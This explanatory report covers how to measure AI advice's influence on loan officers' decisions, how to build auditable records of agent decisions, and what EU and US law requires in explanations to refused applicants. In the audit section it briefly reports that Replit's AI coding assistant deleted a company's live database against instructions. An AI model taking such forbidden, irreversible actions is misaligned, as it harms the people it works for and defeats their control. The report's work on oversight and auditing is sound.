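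### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and let them revise their own. They then calculate how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer first estimates the applicant's risk of default at 10%, then sees the model's estimate of 18% and changes their own to 16%. The officer has moved 6 of the 8 percentage points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.75. An officer who ignored the advice would score 0, and one who adopted it would score 1.

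The formula works poorly when the two estimates start close together. An officer who moves from 17% to 19% after advice of 18% scores 2, despite changing the estimate by only two points. If the officer and the model both start at 18%, the weight is undefined, although the agreement may have made the officer more confident. Averages can also mislead, because a team average of 0.5 could mean that every officer moved halfway or that half ignored the model and half copied it.

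The lender also has to collect the initial estimate before it displays the advice, which takes extra time and may change how officers work. Writing down a number could make them read the file more carefully or defend their first answer, so the measured weight may be lower than in everyday practice. Even an accurate weight doesn't show why an officer changed their estimate. Seeing the 18% may have prompted the officer to reread the bank statements and find a debt they had missed, or the officer may have just trusted the model.

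For yes-or-no decisions, the lender can measure how often officers who first disagreed with the agent's recommendation switched to it. If officers disagreed in 200 cases and switched in 130, the switching rate is 65%. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) collected such data by recording workers' answers before and after they saw an AI suggestion. The study concerned workers' worries about their image, and the treatment group relied on the AI less than the control group. Officers who think changing their answer looks weak might likewise keep their first answer, which would lower the switching rate without making their decisions more independent.

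Researchers can measure the influence of advice without asking people for a first answer if they vary the advice randomly. Suppose half the officers see a risk of 12% and half see 18% for the same applicants, and the two groups' own estimates average 13% and 15%. The 6-point difference in advice has then produced a 2-point difference in estimates. In an experiment on pension investments, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that about 28% to 40% of the difference between AI recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. The advice changed how much risk people took, but it didn't detectably improve their returns for that risk.

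### Hiding the recommendation at random

The lender can measure the agent's effect on actual decisions by hiding its recommendation from the officers in a random half of the files. The agent still assesses those files, so the lender can later compare the officers' decisions with the recommendations they never saw. Suppose each group has 1,000 files, and the agent recommends refusing 360 in each.

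| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of the 360 the agent would refuse | 310 | 200 |
| Refused, of the 640 the agent would approve | 30 | 60 |
| Overall refusal rate | 34% | 26% |
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 92% | 78% |

Showing the recommendation adds 8 percentage points to the refusal rate, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12 points. With only 200 files in each group, the interval would run from about −1 to 17 points, so the lender couldn't rule out that the recommendation had no effect.

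The 8 points understate how many decisions changed, because some of the changes cancel out. Per 1,000 applicants, the recommendation added 110 refusals among those the agent would refuse and prevented 30 among those it would approve, so it changed at least 140 decisions. Officers accepted 92% of the recommendations, but they matched the agent 78% of the time without seeing them.

As with the replay of the employer's letter, these results don't show whether the agent's advice changed the decision for any one applicant. If a recommendation to refuse never makes an officer more lenient, it changed the decision in 110 of the 310 refusals that followed the agent's advice, or 35%. If it sometimes does, the share could be higher, but no more than 52%, because officers working alone approved only 160 of the 360 files.

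Neither percentage shows which refusals depended on the recommendation. Nearly every officer might refuse an applicant with a debt ratio of 40% and a contract that ends in four months. The lender can replay the agent but not the officer, who may remember the file. The lender could ask ten other officers to decide the case without the recommendation. If nine refused, the first officer would probably have refused without it too, but this wouldn't prove it because officers differ.

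### Cost and ethics

Officers may need longer to decide without the recommendation, so some applicants may have to wait. The experiment also treats applicants differently by chance, and the lender may not know at the start whether the agent's advice is good. Hiding good advice may lead officers to approve loans that people can't repay, while showing bad advice may lead them to reject people who could have repaid.

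Lee and colleagues argue that researchers can't ethically show decision-makers a score chosen to put an applicant at a disadvantage. They instead used two models that had similar overall accuracy but often gave the same person different scores, and chose at random which score to display. A lender could do this with two versions of its scoring model. This would test whether loan officers respond to the particular score they see, but it wouldn't measure the effect of having a score at all.

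The lender could also let officers decide alone, then show them the recommendation and allow them to change their decision. Every applicant would then benefit from any useful advice. The drawback, as described above, is that officers who have already committed to an answer may respond differently to the recommendation.

A gradual launch also lets a company measure the tool's influence by comparing officers who have it with those still waiting for it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test of an AI assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba. The company randomly assigned 5,940 new customer service workers to work with or without the assistant, and they handled about 2.56 million chats. Every worker got the assistant the day after the test ended. Companies can therefore run such comparisons on a large scale, although wrongly refusing a loan is more serious than delaying a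 reply to a customer.

Alibaba assigned workers rather than individual chats, and assigning officers rather than individual files would help the lender too. An officer who sees recommendations on half of the files may learn the patterns in the agent's recommendations and apply them to the rest, which would make the effect look smaller. Assigning officers avoids this, but the lender needs more officers, because one unusually strict officer can affect hundreds of decisions.

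The effect may also change as officers get used to the agent. In Rao and colleagues' workshops for NIST, one participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning how people change their behavior as they use AI systems. Another complained that an organization can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules for research on people. By then, the lender may have replaced the version of the agent it wanted to test.

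### The University of Washington hiring experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment that made the comparison acceptance rates leave out. The 528 participants, recruited online, screened résumés for 16 occupations, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. Each participant saw five candidates at a time and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and show whether participants were paying attention.

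Participants made their first selection without AI. They then completed three rounds, in random order, with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias, and took the moderate level from tests of three real language models. The table shows how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

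| Recommendations | AI favored white candidates | Participants favored white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | No recommendation | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly. Under severe bias, their choices moved about 81% of the way from what participants chose without AI to what the AI recommended, whichever group the AI favored. Because the first row shows what participants chose without AI, the other rows measure the AI's influence rather than just agreement with it.

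Asking people what they thought of the AI was a poor substitute for this comparison. Even participants who rated the recommendations poor chose differently when they saw them. A lender therefore can't assume that an officer who distrusts the agent is unaffected by it.

The design probably encouraged reliance. The four candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's choice, whereas most loan files contain evidence that favors one decision. The participants also weren't necessarily recruiters, and no real applicant lost an interview. The round without AI always came first, so practice could have affected the later choices, although participants chose similarly in the neutral rounds. Wilson and colleagues excluded about a third of the original 2,300 selections, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in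 the recommendations.

The evidence for a remedy is weaker. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. In the paper, the order of the tasks had a statistically significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant.

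### When people resist advice

Professionals in real organizations can respond very differently. Lee and colleagues ran their two-model experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show. The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to be admitted, so a dashboard would have shown officers and models largely agreeing. Some agreement was likely even if officers ignored the scores, because the models had learned to predict the university's past admissions decisions. For the same applicant, displaying the higher of the two scores rather than the lower raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

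The result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed got in, so an increase of 1.1 percentage points would improve their chances by roughly a quarter. The two scores were also often close, differing by 1.5 on average across all applicants.

Resisting a score is useful only if the score is wrong. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and others on child-welfare hotline workers, who decided which reports to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool when it displayed an incorrect score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is good evidence that people can recognize bad advice, though it comes from a public agency rather than a company. But in another study they cite, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely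 to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba on what happened after workers took over from an AI agent. The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. One group supervised an agent that handled routine chats, while the other workers handled every chat themselves. The company's logs recorded clicks, typing and views of customers' order histories.

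When the system handed over a chat because the agent couldn't solve the problem, the workers maintained service quality. They did worse when the customer was already upset, sending fewer messages and doing less to seek information and offer solutions. Taking over earlier was associated with better results, but Alibaba didn't assign the timing at random, so the later chats may have been harder to handle.

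A lender's override rate measures how often loan officers reject the model's recommendations, but not how much work they put into those decisions. An officer who rejects a recommendation and then recalculates the applicant's income has done more work than one who rejects it and guesses. Activity logs can help distinguish the two cases if the lender links the logs to the decision.

### What the logs miss

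An officer may get advice that the lender never records. Rao and colleagues note that employees with access to approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some queries. If officers do this while the lender is hiding its agent's recommendations, the experiment will underestimate the effect. For example, if officers ask a chatbot about a quarter of the files in the hidden group, and it influences their decisions as much as the agent would, a true effect of 8 points would appear as 6.

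AI can also shape a decision before anyone sees a recommendation. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares AI summaries of résumés under names that suggest different demographic groups. In one pair, for a senior applied scientist job, GPT-4o-mini linked one candidate's background to a "collaborative and innovative" environment and the other's to the job's "collaborative and communicative aspects". On a scale of agency in the wording, the summaries scored 0.97 and 0.06. The study presents this as an example of an unusually large gap, so the pair doesn't show how often summaries differ this much or whether recruiters respond to the difference.

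In the loan case, the agent might summarize the same letter as "employed, contract under review" or "job ends in four months". An officer who reads only the summary may think they have reached an independent view. If the lender hides the recommendation but leaves the summary and the 18% score on screen, both groups in its experiment will see them, and the comparison will miss their effect. The lender has to decide whether to measure the effect of the recommendation alone or of everything the AI adds.

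Usage logs also don't record what people were thinking. Rao and colleagues note, for example, that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing how people use its models, can't definitively determine the intention behind a request. Asking users is difficult too. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy. A lender that relied on such a survey might learn about the agent's irritating mistakes but little about the recommendations that officers accepted without thinking.

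Setting targets can make the logs less informative. Workshop participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are under pressure to meet it. If the lender requires officers to keep the bank statements open for 30 seconds, some will open them and wait without reading them.

The lender could test whether officers approve the agent's recommendations without reviewing them by putting deliberate mistakes in recommendations for closed or invented files. If the recommendations misstate the applicant's income in 50 files and officers catch the mistake in 20, they have caught 40%. Using these files puts no applicant at risk, but officers may check more carefully if they realize it is a test.

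### The officer's 40 seconds

The documents in the loan file total almost 19,000 tokens, or very roughly 14,000 words. Reading them at an ordinary speed would take about an hour, so the officer can't have read everything in the 40 seconds before accepting the refusal. But the officer may have read the file earlier, or needed only the debt ratio and one line of the policy.

Speed does give the lender a reason to look further. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research finding that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly, and evidence that they rely on them too much when their own knowledge is more valuable. The lender could check whether the officer had a long queue, how long the officer usually takes, and whether anyone opened the documents earlier. It should compare the 40 seconds with the times for other accepted refusals, not with overrides, which may take longer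 simply because the officer has to write a reason.

Even with those records, the conclusion depends on how common quick but careful decisions are. Suppose officers approve 30% of recommendations without review. If 80% of those approvals take less than a minute, compared with 20% of the reviewed ones, the chance that a quick approval had no review is:

0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 63%

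That would justify questioning the officer, but the officer would still have reviewed more than a third of the quick approvals. If officers skip the review in only 5% of cases, the chance that a quick approval was not reviewed falls to 17%.

If the officer read nothing, the review failed, but that doesn't show that the recommendation changed the outcome. The officer might have refused the loan even after reading every page. And an officer who spent an hour on the file before refusing the loan might still have approved it if the agent had recommended approval.

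## Whether the record can serve as evidence

Months after the refusal, the applicant may complain to a regulator or go to court. The lender then has to reconstruct the decision from its records and convince people who have no reason to trust the lender that nobody has altered those records.

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how much of an agent's decision someone could reconstruct from six trace formats: Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, Anthropic, OpenAI, OpenTelemetry (as used by Google's agent platform) and MCP. Software read one example in each format and classified seven properties of the decision as fully recorded, partly recorded, missing, or closed to outside inspection.

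| Property | In the loan case | Formats with a full record |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The documents and figures the agent received | 5 of 6 |
| Policy | The edition of the lending policy that applied | 3 of 6 |
| Operator | The person the agent was working for | 5 of 6 |
| Authorization | What the agent had permission to do | 5 of 6 |
| Reasoning | How the model reached its recommendation | 0 of 6 |
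| Action | The recommendation the agent returned | 6 of 6 |
| Resulting state | What changed in the loan software afterwards | 3 of 6 |

With half credit for partial records, overall completeness ranged from 42.9% for OpenTelemetry and MCP to 85.7% for Amazon and OpenAI. OpenTelemetry and MCP had the same score but different gaps. The OpenTelemetry example identified the operator but lacked the agent's permissions, the policy and the resulting state. A lender could add those three items as its own fields, which would raise OpenTelemetry's score to 85.7%. The MCP example included the agent's permissions but didn't identify the operator.

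These percentages can't be used to rank the vendors. Solozobov worked alone, designed the scheme and software, and applied them to one hand-made example per format, with placeholder data instead of traces from live systems. Amazon's example got full marks for policy because it included a step that named "refund-policy-v3", and the same format would have scored zero for policy without that step.

The result for reasoning is partly true by definition, because the scheme classes a model's internal deliberation as closed to inspection in every format. It does fit the model providers' own documentation, since most customers get a summary of that reasoning at best.

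Solozobov also applied the scheme to public reports of an incident in July 2025, when Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. The reports showed what the assistant did and for whom, but not which policy applied or what the assistant had permission to do. Replit's own logs may have contained more information.

### Five conditions for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose five conditions for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action, and argue that all five are necessary.

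| Condition | What the auditor asks about the loan | How the record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The trace shows a model call but not the recommendation |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | An earlier run recommended approval, and nobody kept it |
| Policy checkability | Did the process follow the rules? | The record lacks a field that the rule depends on |
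| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the officer for a step the agent took |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could edit an entry without leaving a sign |

With text recording off, as it is by default, the trace of the loan run would fail the first condition. Nian and colleagues distinguish the share of actions that appear in a record from the share of each action's details that it keeps. A log can include every call and still omit the arguments and results an auditor needs.

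The paper proves that a policy rule is undecidable for a run if the rule depends on a field that the record lacks for every step that could settle the matter. This holds however many other events the log contains.

A lender might require officers to open the bank statements before refusing a loan. If the lender's software doesn't log when officers open documents, an auditor can't check the rule for any refusal, and recording more of the agent's steps won't help. The lender may be able to get the missing data from another system, such as the document store's access log if it keeps one, and join it to the decision record.

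Leaving out cases that can't be checked can make compliance look better than it is. Suppose 700 of 1,000 refusals have the field needed to check whether officers followed the rule, and they followed it in 680 of those. A dashboard that leaves out the other 300 will show 97% compliance, but the true figure could be anywhere from 68% to 98%, depending on what happened in those 300.

A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the record has no entry for a supervisor's review, either the review never took place or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as unsolved. For the loan, the software could write "no supervisor review required" when it skips that phase, so that a missing entry would always indicate a fault.

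Better records need not slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against the company's rules before the call runs and then writes a tamper-evident record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. The loan agent fetched documents three times, so the checks would add about 25 milliseconds to a run of 11.8 seconds. Some calls would take far longer, because Aegis can hold a call until a person approves it. It also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The Aegis paper shares an author with Nian and colleagues' paper, so this isn't an independent test.

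If there are no logs, an investigator may still recover a little information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote which part. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in ordinary tests, but only 22% to 24% when the researchers had removed all the agents' identifiers. It can't show whether an agent followed a policy. It also has to influence the model's choice of words as it writes, so a lender that uses a hosted model would need the provider's cooperation.

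### What a hash chain proves

Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels: none, append-only storage, a hash chain, and digital signatures. Append-only storage stops people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash chain makes changes detectable by using each entry's hash to calculate the next entry's hash. The short codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

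```
1  10:13:58  Agent reads employer's letter: "ends in four months"
             previous: none    hash: a41f

2  10:14:07  Software displays recommendation: refuse
             previous: a41f    hash: 7be0

3  10:14:47  Officer 312 decides: refuse
             previous: 7be0    hash: c92d
```

If H is the function that computes a hash, then:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

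Suppose an employee later changes "ends in four months" to "is permanent". The first entry no longer produces `a41f`, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will notice. If the employee also replaces `a41f` with the new hash, the second entry stops matching. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every hash from the altered entry onward.

Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the entire chain, and the new one will look valid. To guard against this, the lender needs to keep a copy of the latest hash where it can't change it, for example by sending the hash (here `c92d`) to an outside timestamping service each day. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one the service holds. A digital signature also helps, because an intruder can't forge it without the secret key, but a lender that holds the key can still sign a false version.

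An outside copy of the latest hash also protects the end of the log. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still match each other and contain no sign of the third.

A hash chain cannot guarantee that the log was complete or accurate when it was written. If the agent misread an income of 3,200 as 2,300, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. If the software never recorded an event, every hash will still match. In 2025, for example, Microsoft 365 Copilot could in some circumstances read a file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log.

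Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that copied data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. The party offering the copy then doesn't need to call a witness to authenticate it. The other side can still argue that the original was wrong or left something out.

Vendors sometimes present hashing as a way to comply with the law. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product, which adds hashes to trace records and assembles evidence packages that "map to" Articles 12, 14, 19, 26(6) and 50 of the EU AI Act. Article 14 concerns human oversight, including people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A hash can help show that nobody altered the record of the officer's click, but the officer may still have lacked the time, training or authority to disagree.

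### What each law asks for

| Rule | What it asks for | Tool output that would help | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | A log: the system must be able to record events automatically | Traces with versions, scores and errors | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | A log: the provider keeps it for at least six months | A trace store with a set retention period | 2 December 2027 |
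| AI Act, Article 26 | Human oversight, monitoring and a log | Decision records, drift reports and stored traces | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the affected person | A linked decision record and tested replays | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation and a copy of personal data | Tested counterfactuals and an export of stored data | Already applies |
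| US Regulation B | An explanation: the main reasons for refusing credit | Checked reason codes and the officer's recorded reasons | Already applies |

The dates for the AI Act are those for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which Annex III of the Act classes as "high-risk", along with systems for recruiting staff. Annex III doesn't list choosing a supplier, so a company can use an agent for that without these duties.

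### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

Article 12 requires that a system be able to keep a log. The log has to help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes to it. The article lists required entries in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. For a loan agent, it doesn't mention prompts, reasoning text or the officer's decision, so a lender could probably comply with a log that wouldn't help explain a particular refusal.

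Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the organization that uses the system. A lender that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

Under Article 26, the lender has to keep logs, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Observability products can supply some of the evidence of compliance. If their records show an officer accepting hundreds of recommendations in a few seconds each, without opening a document, that officer probably isn't overseeing much. But evidence of competence and authority has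 to come from training records, job descriptions and what happens to officers who disagree.

Article 86 is the provision applicants are most likely to use. When a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A trace alone wouldn't meet this requirement, because a list of spans isn't a clear explanation and usually ends before the officer decides.

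Article 86, in Chapter IX, kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus amended no articles between 77 and 95. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date for when the Act became generally applicable.

Whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 today is less certain. It covers high-risk systems, but Article 6, which defines them, has been postponed to December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed it too if they had wanted to. The Commission's guidelines on classification are unlikely to resolve the question soon. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they were still a draft in May 2026, and the final version is due in August 2027.

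A lender that launched its agent in 2026 could also claim to be exempt from both Article 86 and the logging duties, possibly for years. Under Article 111(2), as rewritten by the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if those systems' designs change significantly from then on, and "operators" includes deployers. The claim would be harder to maintain if the lender kept replacing the agent's model, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

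Public bodies that enforce equality law may also want the record, as applicants may. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies can request documentation kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. That authority can then ask the lender for it. Even if one applicant's explanation looks reasonable, a thousand decision records could show that officers make exceptions more often for temporary workers from one group than for those from another.

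### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people access to information about automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained the extent of this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak.

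The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

For the lender's scoring model, a counterfactual explanation fits that description. "With a typical debt ratio, your score would have been 11% instead of 18%" is the kind of statement the Court had in mind, provided the lender has run the model to check it. The full table of Shapley values and the eight spans of the loan trace would be much weaker answers.

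The agent is harder to explain. The lender can list the documents the agent received and the policy it had to apply, and can report what happened when it replayed the case with one document changed. The lender can't state the principles the model used to weigh the employer's letter, because it doesn't know them. The ruling concerned a credit assessment, so courts will have to work out what it requires of a company that uses a language model.

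The lender also cannot refuse to explain just by claiming that the method is a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

These rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the loan case an officer made the final decision, but the rights may still apply. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023 (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. A separate credit agency produced that score, so the lender in the loan case could argue that its own process is different.

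The officer's independence then becomes a legal question as well as a scientific one. In the earlier hypothetical experiment, officers matched the agent's recommendation in 92% of cases when they saw it and 78% when they didn't. Neither figure is a legal threshold, but an applicant's lawyer would want both, which gives a cautious lender a reason not to run the experiment.

If the decision counts as solely automated, the applicant generally also has the right to have a person intervene, to state their own view and to contest the result. An officer who reopens the file and sees the same recommendation may repeat the first decision. A different officer who hasn't seen the recommendation would give a better review.

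### US reasons for refusing credit

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but doesn't require them to provide a system trace. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons for a refusal must be specific, so it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

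Reason codes can meet this requirement for a scoring model if they correspond to the inputs that lowered the applicant's chances. The official commentary on the rule also covers decisions that combine a score with a person's judgment. If the score doesn't settle an application and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's judgment. The reasons from the person's judgment must relate to factors that person actually reviewed.

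That last requirement is hard to apply to this lender. The agent reviewed the employer's letter, but the officer may not have. If the officer read only the agent's recommendation, which mentions the debt ratio and not the letter, the lender can't honestly claim that the officer considered the contract. Yet the replay showed that the letter made the agent much more likely to recommend refusal, so a notice that mentions only debt could leave out a main cause. Regulation B predates agents that read documents for the decision-maker, and its commentary doesn't specify whose review counts.

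The lender can avoid part of the problem by having officers record their reasons when they decide. The decision record shown earlier has no field for this. People can also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions, but a reason recorded at the time is better evidence than one reconstructed after a complaint.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for vague reasons, or pick the nearest phrase on the standard form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason. In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents from various years, so a lender should check a circular's status before relying on it. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

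### Keeping the record and protecting privacy

Laws differ on how long a trace must be kept. The AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and other recorded information used in evaluating them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. If the trace contains the only copy of the agent's recommendation, a product that deletes traces after 30 days could put a US lender in breach.

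The GDPR, however, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act doesn't override these requirements, because under Article 2(7), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data processed under the Act. The Act's six-month minimum retention period is for logs of events, so it isn't a general permission to keep the text of every prompt.

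But the lender needs the prompts to replay a case. Masking names and account numbers reduces the privacy risk, but a bank statement with the name removed can still identify someone through their employer, salary and local shops.

The lender can at least avoid making unnecessary copies. An agent that calls its model ten times may send the same bank statement ten times, and a trace that records every prompt will contain ten copies. The lender could instead keep one copy in the loan file and store only its hash and location in the trace. It would then have only one copy to delete when the retention period ends. If the applicant has complained by then, the lender can keep that applicant's file until the dispute is over without keeping everyone else's.

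This arrangement also works with a hash chain if the chain covers only the hash of the employer's letter. The entries then still match after the letter is deleted, whereas an entry covering the letter's full text could no longer be checked.

However, the hash of a short fact can reveal the fact. Someone who knows that an entry contains a monthly income in whole euros below 10,000 can calculate all 10,000 possible hashes and look for the match. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each fact before hashing it, then deleting that number along with the fact.

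Applicants can ask to see what the lender has kept. In 2023, the EU Court held in case C-487/21 that people are entitled to a faithful and intelligible copy of their personal data. Stored prompts, the agent's recommendation and any summary of its reasoning would probably contain such data. A lender that keeps reasoning summaries for its engineers should therefore expect applicants to read them, including speculation the model later dropped.

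The officer's own rights can limit what the applicant learns. In another 2023 case, *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a bank customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn when and why they had done so, but could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. The loan applicant might therefore learn that an officer opened the file at 10:14, but not that it was Officer 312.

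### What the applicant could be told

Suppose the agent read every figure correctly, and the lender has carried out the replay with and without the employer's letter. The officer also recorded two reasons at the time: the debt ratio and the temporary contract. The lender could truthfully write:

> We have refused your loan application. A credit officer made the decision after seeing a risk score from a statistical model and an AI system's recommendation to refuse. The officer gave two reasons. Your debt repayments are 920 a month, which is 40% of your income, and our limit is 35%. We can make exceptions for people with secure jobs, but according to your employer's letter, your contract ends in four months. The statistical model put your risk of default at 18%. Our cut-off is 15%, and the average for all applicants is 8%. Compared with a typical applicant, your debt added 5.5 points and your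 short time in your job added 4.5. With a typical level of debt and no other change, your score would have been 11%, which is below the cut-off but would not have guaranteed a loan. The AI system's written recommendation mentioned your debt but not your contract. When we ran the system again to check, it recommended refusal in 18 of 20 runs with your employer's letter and in 7 of 20 without it, so the letter made refusal more likely. We have not tested whether a permanent contract would have led it to recommend approval. The officer accepted the recommendation 40 seconds after it appeared. We do not know how much of your file the officer had read, or whether the officer would have refused the loan without the recommendation. If you tell us that any of these figures are wrong or that your employer has renewed your contract, a different officer will review your application without seeing the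 AI system's recommendation.

This is more than a US notice would need, where two specific reasons might be enough if they were the real ones. In the EU, a shorter version could leave out the number of replays but should still explain the AI system's role.

The lender can write the letter only because it kept the documents and figures, asked the officer for reasons at the time, and ran the replay while the model version was still available.

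Its lawyers would probably want to cut the paragraph about the 40 seconds. The letter would still be truthful without it, as long as nobody replaced it with a claim that the officer had carefully reviewed the file.
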